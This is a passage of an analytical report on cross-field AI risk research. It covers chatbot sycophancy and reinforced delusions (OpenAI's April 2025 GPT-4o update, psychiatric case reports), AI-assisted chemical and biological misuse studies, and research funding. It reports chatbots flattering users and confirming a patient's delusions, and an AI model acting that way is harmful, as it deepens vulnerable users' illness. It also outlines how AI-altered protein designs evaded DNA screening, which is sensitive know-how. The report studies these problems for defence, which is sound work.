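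Going by these dates, the two literatures connected only after the harm had been reported, about 22 months after both the sycophancy research and the psychiatric warning were published. A full count of citations between sycophancy papers and psychiatric papers would be stronger evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. Few people read the warning, a 2023 editorial, in the meantime. Dolan reports that it had about 100 views a month until May 2025 and more than 1,300 in June.

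*The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks more broadly at how often machine-learning researchers cite psychology. It covers 25,843 papers, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, from seven leading venues for AI and language processing. Of the 3,962 papers about language models, 1,006 (about a quarter) cited at least one psychology paper. The study counted a cited paper as psychology only if a public database classed it that way, so it may have missed citations of purely medical papers on psychosis.

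Language-model researchers cited clinical psychology and education less than any other area of psychology, and cited work on measurement, decision-making and the brain much more. Citation counts overstate how much psychology they used, because four of the ten most cited papers supply tools for measuring agreement, correlation or attitudes. Researchers can use such tools, including Cohen's kappa, without learning anything about the mind.

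Jiang and colleagues sorted the language-model papers into eight topics, and nearly all of the topics drew on every part of psychology. The exception they name is research on training and adapting models, which did not draw on clinical psychology. Work on sycophancy would fall under that topic.

They suggest several reasons. Clinical research often needs long studies with many people, which slows down a fast-moving field. It also uses sensitive patient data that researchers can't easily share. And many clinical papers about AI go to conferences on human-computer interaction, which Jiang and colleagues did not include, so some of the missing work may exist elsewhere.

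*A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (2026), a more recent survey, has the same gap. It covers six subfields of psychology, from cognitive psychology to the study of language, but not clinical psychology.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed account of a sycophantic chatbot reaching the public. It describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

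OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious use but also covered questions about suicide and health. No test used to approve the release measured sycophancy.

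Some of OpenAI's in-house testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite these few testers' impressions. It later called that the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

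The user test was likely to miss the problem because it measured approval, which the new training signal also rewarded. If people enjoy being flattered, a model that flatters them will do better on both. Doctors face the same problem when patients like a treatment that harms them, so they measure health as well as satisfaction.

OpenAI knew something about the risk. It had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. By then, a randomised study of chatbots' psychological effects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab was public. One person with clinical training and the power to stop the release might have helped more than closer contact between the two literatures. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers, and a psychiatrist might have reacted differently to a chatbot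 that agreed with everything.

### Patients who used chatbots

In his second editorial, Østergaard asked for three kinds of research: case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments with volunteers. Clinicians have so far published mostly case reports. The first, in December 2025, described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She was also short of sleep and taking medication for depression and attention deficit disorder, either of which might have contributed.

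*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a man who used a chatbot to make sense of his experiences with psychedelic drugs. The chatbot presented his symptoms as a spiritual awakening. The report is one of the first to print what the chatbot wrote, which lets other clinicians judge the exchange. But drugs are the most likely cause of the psychosis, as the title indicates.

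In a Danish case that is harder to explain away, a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret movement that could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. The chat log shows that ChatGPT consistently encouraged the belief, even while he was in a psychiatric ward. He recovered and was working full time seven months after leaving hospital.

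He and his psychiatrists believe he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. They may be right, but their belief can't be tested, and he was also finishing a thesis, had an injured foot, and had just learned that both his parents were seriously ill.

Østergaard and his colleagues also searched the notes of a large Danish psychiatric service for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*, an article for Australian doctors, reports that they found more than 180 mentions in the records of around 54,000 patients. In 38 patients, chatbot use appeared to have done harm, most often by worsening or strengthening a delusion. The true number could be higher, because psychiatrists who never ask about chatbots won't write about them, or lower, because some of those patients might have got worse anyway.

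### Estimates from OpenAI's own data

OpenAI can look for signs of mental illness in ChatGPT conversations that psychiatrists can't see. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a state of extreme energy and elation that can include delusions. About 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and another 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

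OpenAI warns that those numbers are not precise. When a condition is rare, even a good test flags many healthy people. Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer 99 percent of the time. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who have the condition and wrongly flags 9,999 who don't, so about 1 in 100 of the people it flags are ill. OpenAI does not give the error rate of its own system, so nobody outside the company can correct its numbers for these false positives.

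The estimates show how many vulnerable people a change in the model could reach, such as an update that makes it agree with everyone. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because people have psychosis and suicidal thoughts whether or not they use chatbots, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will include some of them.

Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed young adults. Those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner, and much more likely to report delusion-like experiences with one. Because they surveyed everyone only once, the results don't show whether chatbot use came before the symptoms. Lonely or frightened people may turn to a chatbot because they are already becoming ill.

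### Do chatbots cause delusions?

Sceptics point out that patients have built delusions around new technology for generations. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) describes patients who believed that the radio or television was sending them private messages. On this view, people who would once have had delusions about radio or television now have them about chatbots.

The same commentary accepts one important difference, that a chatbot replies. A newsreader could not confirm to a viewer that she had been speaking to him in particular. Psychological treatment depends on gently challenging patients as well as supporting them, and training a model to satisfy its users works against that.

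Tests with written prompts show that chatbots respond badly to signs of psychosis. Elaine Shen and colleagues published one such test in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, as Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* noted. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, a digest for clinicians, reports that every version of ChatGPT the team tested did significantly worse on psychotic prompts than on other prompts. The newer models did somewhat better, but not well enough to remove the concern.

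Dolan (2026) gave a more alarming number for the same study in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. Such a ratio depends heavily on the comparison. A chatbot that mishandles 1 percent of ordinary messages and 26 percent of psychotic ones has a ratio of 26, but so does one that mishandles 0.1 percent and 2.6 percent, which would worry a psychiatrist much less.

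Another test, by Yeung and colleagues, used simulated users whose messages became increasingly delusional. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that all kinds of chatbots reinforced the delusions to different degrees, and were especially likely to do so when the user only hinted at the delusion. The review found seven articles on what the press calls AI psychosis. Yeung's was the only one with data of this kind, and the other six were conceptual.

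These tests show that chatbots sometimes confirm delusions, which is the middle step in the chain. They can't show what happens to people afterwards, because no real person was involved. Case reports do involve patients, but they can't rule out coincidence. If one person in 10,000 has a first episode of psychosis or mania each year, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have one even if the chatbot were harmless, and some of them would have been using it heavily. Long nights with a chatbot may also be an early symptom of mania rather than a cause, since people who are becoming manic often talk more and sleep less.

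The evidence is fairly good that chatbots can reinforce a delusion that has already begun, because the chat logs and the controlled tests both support this. The claim that chatbots make healthy people ill rests on a handful of cases. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he is quite sure of a causal link, but that his opinion is "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (2025) uses AI psychosis as a descriptive label and makes no causal claim.

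Psychiatrists have at least taken up the machine-learning explanation. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) proposes that chatbots strengthen a delusion through a combination of mirroring the user's language, producing highly personal content, and validating ideas without checking them against reality. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes psychiatrists and computer scientists, proposes an explanation that combines the user's existing vulnerability with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. Both papers present these mechanisms as provisional.

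### Why clinical studies are slow

The best evidence is in private conversations. OpenAI has the chat logs and hospitals have the medical records, but neither has both. The Danish man mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but the staff did not ask further. About six months after leaving hospital, he saw a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the log only after that. Researchers who wanted a hundred such logs would need consent from a hundred people, many of whom may be ashamed of what they wrote.

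The most direct test of whether chatbot flattery contributes to psychosis would randomly assign people prone to it to a flattering chatbot or a blunt one, and see who became ill. A medical ethics committee would be unlikely to approve this, since the researchers would be exposing patients to something they suspect is harmful. Healthy volunteers are safer to study, but few of them would develop delusions in any study of a practical size. Researchers could instead measure smaller changes, such as how confident people become in an odd idea after an hour of agreement, but this would not show whether flattery can lead to illness.

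Chatbots also change quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and by October 2025 GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default model. A clinical study can easily take longer than that to get approval, recruit patients and follow them up, so by the time it is published, the company can fairly reply that nobody uses that model any more. Researchers could get round this by varying only how readily a chatbot agrees, as Østergaard has proposed. The result should still be useful after the model is gone.

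A chatbot company could do part of this work much faster, because it already gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen users and could compare how many people in each group later show signs of psychosis. If 0.07 percent of users show such signs in a week, a study would need about 2.4 million people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 0.077 percent. No hospital could recruit that many, but ChatGPT has enough users. To avoid exposing anyone to extra risk, the company could compare its current model with a less agreeable one. Errors in flagging conversations would make a difference harder to detect, so the groups might need to be even larger.

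### Clinicians in model testing

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the October work. They wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, advised on what makes a good answer, and rated more than 1,800 responses. The table compares their ratings with the results of OpenAI's automated tests. The clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared the new GPT-5 with the August 2025 version.

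| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The gains on the automated tests look much larger than those in the clinicians' ratings, probably in part because of how OpenAI chose the test cases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. An older model will score badly on questions picked because older models failed them, so a new model with the same overall error rate but different errors would appear to have improved.

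The clinicians' ratings are also limited, because any two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If each had rejected half the answers at random, they would have agreed 50 percent of the time, so 74 percent agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48. Psychiatrists have long experience of talking to delusional patients in person, but there is no settled standard for how a chatbot should do it.

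Outside OpenAI, psychological testing of models still seems to be uncommon. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, argue that existing tests rarely assess psychological effects directly. Some of them run or advise companies in the field and could benefit from more such testing, but the GPT-4o episode supports their point. Clinicians have mostly judged single answers or test conversations. To learn whether better scores mean fewer people in hospital, they would have to follow real users over time, which requires the logs.

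## AI misuse in chemistry and biology: who noticed and who could test it

Psychiatrists learned that chatbots could reinforce delusions partly because patients fell ill. Researchers have to find out whether AI can help someone make a chemical or biological weapon before anyone is harmed. Few people know both what the software can do and what a chemist or biologist could do with its output. Since 2021, several groups have brought the two kinds of knowledge together. The earliest attempt required a conference invitation and a few hours of computing, while later ones took years.

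### An invitation from a Swiss laboratory

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, builds machine-learning software that helps chemists look for new drugs. Some of its programs predict which molecules will be toxic, so that chemists can discard them. In 2021 the company spoke at Convergence, a conference on how new science might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against such weapons, organises the conference every two years and had invited the company to explain how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI.

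To prepare the talk, the company set its software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 that met the chosen threshold, including several known chemical weapons that were not in its training data. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company described the experiment in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, written with Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory and Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist who studies biological threats. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina told reporters that the experiment felt "a little surreal" because the work was no different from the company's usual search for drugs.

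The company had never thought about this kind of misuse, although it had worked on a deadly virus and on nerve toxins. Its scientists worked on computers and associated security with people who handle dangerous materials. They had spent decades trying to make drugs safer. Their training hadn't taught them to consider misuse, and machine-learning research did not require it. Discussions of AI's harms in their field mostly covered safety, privacy, discrimination and crime, and seldom national security. The commentary therefore recommended more ethics training for science students, especially those in computing.

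The company already had the technical knowledge to ask whether its software could help find poisons, since a program that predicts toxicity can be used to find toxic molecules as well as avoid them. It had no reason to ask until a single invitation connected it with Spiez Laboratory, which was interested in the question but lacked the software. The invitation depended on the organisers knowing that such companies existed and might be worth asking, and no university department or journal was responsible for knowing this.

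In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) thought the alarm was overstated and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons. A list of molecules is far from being a weapon, and the company neither made any of them nor checked whether anyone could. Its scientists also accepted that a person would still need some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the danger, but experienced scientists had still overlooked it.

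### Confidential work on DNA screening

Companies that make DNA for biologists use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker were preparing for a workshop on AI safety in protein design. They used AI to generate altered genetic codes for a known toxin and sent them to four DNA companies. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that virtually all the codes passed the screening. At the workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the team not to distribute their paper.

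AI researchers could find this weakness but not repair it, because other companies owned the screening software. Horvitz and Wittmann therefore put together a larger team. The contributors listed on Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page include Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, and people from two DNA suppliers and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

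In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that the partners worked in confidence for ten months. They copied a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw keep it quiet until users have a fix. The team told screening companies and policymakers about the problem and helped develop a fix. They published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the fix.

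The researchers eventually tested more than 75,000 altered versions of hazardous proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, a public radio report, says the improved software still misses a small fraction of them. The study was done on computers, so it does not show that the altered proteins would have been harmful. But the software's failure to recognise them was reason enough for a screening company to act.

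### Who may read the data

The team then had to decide how much to publish. Other scientists need to see a study's methods and data to check it, but this study's data could also have helped someone evade the screening. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted to withhold material.

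A journal's usual choices fit this problem badly. If authors publish everything, they lose control of the information. If they withhold details and answer requests themselves, readers depend on the authors' judgement and continued availability. The drug-discovery commentary left out details that its authors made available during review, which helped the reviewers but not later researchers.

IBBIS keeps the DNA study's sensitive material and decides who may see it. Researchers who want access give their name, institution and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The data and code are grouped into tiers by how hazardous they are, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the risk has passed, and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS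 an endowment to pay for this indefinitely.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. Few university teams could have paid for an endowment, and a committee checking whether applicants are legitimate may find it easier to approve someone from a famous institution than a newcomer. Most readers also have to trust conclusions they cannot check. The arrangement is still better than leaving the decision to the authors alone. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes two proposals for similar systems, one for biological data and the other for AI tools used in biology.

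### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Both studies examined what software could produce, so neither could show whether AI helps an untrained person do hands-on laboratory work. By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that test skills relevant to virology.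 The materials were low-risk, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 percent), against five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8 percent. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, so the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference at the much lower rates that occurred. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

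The individual tasks gave more information because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they added after the fact. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the chance of success, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it. The model put the probability of some benefit at about 85 percent.

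Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI lost some faith in it between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are easier to show than to describe. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. This second explanation is less reassuring, because companies can correct bad advice by building better models. The paper's summary chart shows the advice becoming more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026.

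### What it took to run the trial

A machine-learning team could have written another test for the models but would have had trouble judging the quality of a novice's sample. Biologists could have judged the samples, but ordinary chatbots might have refused to answer some of the participants' questions, and the trial would then have measured those refusals. The models in the trial ran without the safety filters that normally block such requests. Staff from several AI companies also helped design and run the study.

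An independent statistician assigned the participants to groups, and an ethics board approved the protocol. An advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous. Two funders had a representative on that board. One of them, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies and had an interest in the result. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main analysis before they knew who had been in which group.

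In a METR post, one of the organisers says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Some written biology tests have cost a similar amount, including one estimated at $2.9 million. The organiser thinks finding people who can run such a trial, especially its day-to-day operations, is a greater obstacle than cost.

### Results about last year's models

As with clinical studies of chatbots, the models changed faster than researchers could study them. Four new leading models came out during the eight-week trial. Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, when they had little time left to use either. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. It cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, published that same month, but the participants had mostly used Claude 4 and other models available in June 2025.

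Part of this delay is unavoidable, because people need weeks to learn laboratory work and researchers need time to check the results. An AI company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The METR author therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, on several models at once, to check whether the quicker written tests predict results in real laboratories. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model to a trial is cheap.

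Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, says the group intends to repeat the study as models and their users improve. Repeated trials would work for a model that a company runs on its own computers, since the company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but not for a model that people have already downloaded. They also would not help if the danger became serious between trials.

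### Why the companies worry more than the trial suggests

AI companies have become more cautious, while the best laboratory trial has found no clear effect. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026. By September all three were expanding their biological testing and access controls, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

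These positions don't contradict each other. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 isn't good evidence that AI helped, which was the question in the trial, or that it didn't, which was the companies' question.

The companies also rely heavily on written tests, which they can run on every model before release. One has 322 troubleshooting questions in virology. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI helped novices substantially across eight sets of computer-based tasks, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Testing a model by itself can therefore overstate what an ordinary user will achieve with it.

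The British government's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results than the trial. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan. The institute also said that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but this alone does not show how many would have succeeded without it.

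| Source | What novices did | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Wrote laboratory plans | Almost 5 times as likely to be workable |
| Hong and colleagues | Hands-on laboratory tasks | About 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

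The measured benefit is much smaller for work done by hand, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks and models.

The trial also measured average novices, while the companies worry about the rare person who is more capable or determined. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, which a more practised user might have done. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying a working laboratory and the materials. It did not measure motive either. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the necessary expertise.

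The trial is the better guide to what AI did for beginners in mid-2025, and METR's author says it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But the trial is weak grounds for relaxing safeguards on newer models. Good safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show a danger will start too late.

A permanent laboratory could shorten the delay by keeping a trained team together between trials. Britain has announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. It is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. If the lab tests the two companies' models, it will depend on them for much of its funding.

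## Who funds research on AI risks that span fields

Research on AI risks that span fields is funded mainly by governments, a small number of philanthropic donors and AI companies. The Boston laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, more than most university departments could have paid. Studies of cross-field effects often need money on this scale because they need people from several fields. Funders have a say in which effects researchers look for, and one of the Boston trial's funders was an association of AI companies.

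Three British public programmes have recently paid for work that crosses fields.

| Programme | Money | Size of grants | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £4m in the first phase | up to £200,000 | over 300 | 20 |
| Alignment Project | £27m | £50,000 to £1m | over 800 | 60 |
| Cross-council pilot scheme | £65m | projects costing £200,000 to £1.2m | 1,555 outlines | 68 |

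### Grants for risks outside the model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is best known for testing individual models, but in 2024 it also began to fund research on systemic AI safety. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes this as work on the broader risks to society from deploying AI, beyond what any single model can do. If every bank bought the same trading program, the program could pass all its maker's tests and still start a crash because all the banks would sell at once.

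Universities, businesses and nonprofits in Britain and abroad could apply for the Systemic Safety Grants. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the initial £4 million would grow to £8.5 million. According to AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82. A panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed those, and AISI chose the 20 recipients.

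Some of the 20 projects combine fields that rarely work together. At Oxford, a roboticist and a philosopher are working on how an AI system should act when neither of two options is better. Other teams are studying how organisations can learn from AI accidents, what training union members need, and how false content could stir up disorder after a security incident. Three projects study how AI agents behave towards one another, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found to be a rare subject in papers on both safety and ethics. None of the 20 titles mentions mental health, although the call was broad enough to include it.

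It is too early to say much about results, because AISI's *Grants* page lists the projects as still under way. AISI's original notice, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, said that the institute would later invite bids for more substantial projects, but the grants page mentions none. A grant of £200,000 pays for perhaps two researchers for a year. That may be enough to describe a risk, but it is rarely enough to follow how the risk develops in a hospital or a workforce.

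### Economists and mathematicians on alignment

AISI's larger programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by the time it announced its first awards. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists backers including government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several charities, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

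Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries applied for grants. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full versions. One grant went to a team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result. They plan to apply it to AI systems, particularly to what a system should remember and forget about its users.

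This work is interdisciplinary, but AI safety researchers set the problem. The programme invites economists to work on making an AI system follow instructions, not on what happens to wages if the system does so perfectly. Research on such cross-field effects fits the systemic grants better, but their first phase had less than a sixth of the money.

The companies' contributions create a conflict of interest, since they benefit if public research concentrates on problems they want solved. The conflict is less serious because AISI, rather than OpenAI, controls the selection. Dependence on outside contributions may also make the programme harder to repeat. According to the announcement, the next round would open in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

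### A scheme for proposals between research councils

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of Britain's seven research councils, requires each proposal to have a lead council that covers at least 51 percent of it. A project split equally among computing, psychiatry and sociology has no lead council. In May 2023 UKRI opened a pilot scheme for such proposals, on any topic the applicants chose.

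*Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how UKRI chose which interdisciplinary proposals to fund. UKRI recruited about 300 assessors from more than 1,300 volunteers, trained them to judge interdisciplinary proposals, and replaced the usual written reviews with panels. Each panel covered a pair of broad areas, such as biomedicine and engineering. At the outline stage of the first round, panel chairs met to discuss only the proposals on which assessors' scores diverged. From the next stage on, full panels discussed the proposals. In the first round, UKRI funded the top proposals outright and chose 18 of the 27 proposals in the next band by lottery.

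Only 36 of the 979 outline proposals in the first round won a grant, or 3.7 percent. In the second round 32 of 576 did, or 5.6 percent, but universities had first screened out many of their own candidates. The Economic and Social Research Council funded 11.7 percent of applications to its own open scheme in 2022–23, according to Times Higher Education's *Shockingly low ESRC success rates raise social sciences alarm*. An outline takes less work than a full proposal, so more people will apply. Of the applicants UKRI invited to write a full proposal, 21 percent won a grant in the first round and 33 percent in the second.

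Davé and colleagues compared the winning projects with other UKRI grants on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, H = Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of a project in field i. A project in one field scores 1, and one split evenly among four fields scores 0.25. The pilot's projects averaged 0.31 in the first round and 0.29 in the second, equivalent to a little over three equal fields. Projects funded through the ordinary lead-council route averaged 0.435, or about 2.3 equal fields. But an existing programme on the physics of living things scored 0.30 without any of the pilot's new procedures. The index also doesn't measure how far apart the fields are, which mattered a good deal in the Australian data.

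The evaluators assessed how UKRI chose projects but not what the projects found, because most are still running. Applicants and assessors liked the process, though many applicants thought two years was too short to build a collaboration. Some of the proposals may have suited other schemes. In UKRI's survey of applicants, published in the technical annexes, 41 percent said they would have reworked their proposal for another of UKRI's open schemes if this one had not existed.

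Assessors whose own expertise spanned the sciences and the humanities or social sciences tended to give interdisciplinary work lower scores than other assessors did. Davé and colleagues suggest that these assessors know what real integration looks like and are harder to impress. If so, low scores do not always come from ignorance, and better-qualified reviewers would not always give higher ones.

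The scheme had no quota for AI, but some of the money went to AI-related research. The University of Oxford's *New research advancing children's digital autonomy receives UKRI funding* describes a project on children who grow up with connected toys, voice assistants and online learning. UKRI has also funded AI research by topic. Its *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* covers three projects, one of which is building tools that let people with no background in AI help audit it.

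UKRI decided not to continue the pilot in its spending plans for 2026 to 2029, despite the favourable evaluation. Proposals that span councils go back to the lead-council route, which UKRI has promised to review.

### Grant terminations in the United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US public funder of basic research outside medicine. On 18 April 2025 it announced new priorities and began canceling grants. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reported the government's figure of 402 grants worth $233 million for the first wave, while Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put the value at about $328 million. By 21 May the total had passed 1,700, including 800 grants in science education and nearly 300 in the social sciences, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025).

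One of the targets was research aimed at combating misinformation, which NSF said it would no longer support, according to The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025). The policy followed an executive order in which President Trump accused the previous government of using the fight against misinformation to censor lawful speech. A censor could use a tool that detects false claims, but that worry applies less to some of the cancelled work, such as a University of Texas psychologist's study of why some people are more easily misled than others.

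In *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation* (NSF), Bainbridge (2025) found 314 NSF grants whose summaries used the word "misinformation" or "disinformation". NSF had cancelled 68 of them, and most of the rest had already finished. The few researchers he contacted had received no explanation and no right of appeal. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* quotes a May 2025 message from an NSF official, who wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of misinformation grants to terminate. The president's science adviser had told Congress that the White House did not decide which proposals NSF funds. A spokesperson later said the adviser had been speaking only for his own office.

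Much of this research was already interdisciplinary. Bainbridge traced 258 grants behind publications that mention misinformation, and found that 153 came from NSF's computing directorate and 52 from its social science directorate. A ban by topic therefore affected both fields. Yet NSF planned no other cuts to AI research, and in July 2025 it announced five new AI institutes at $20 million each.

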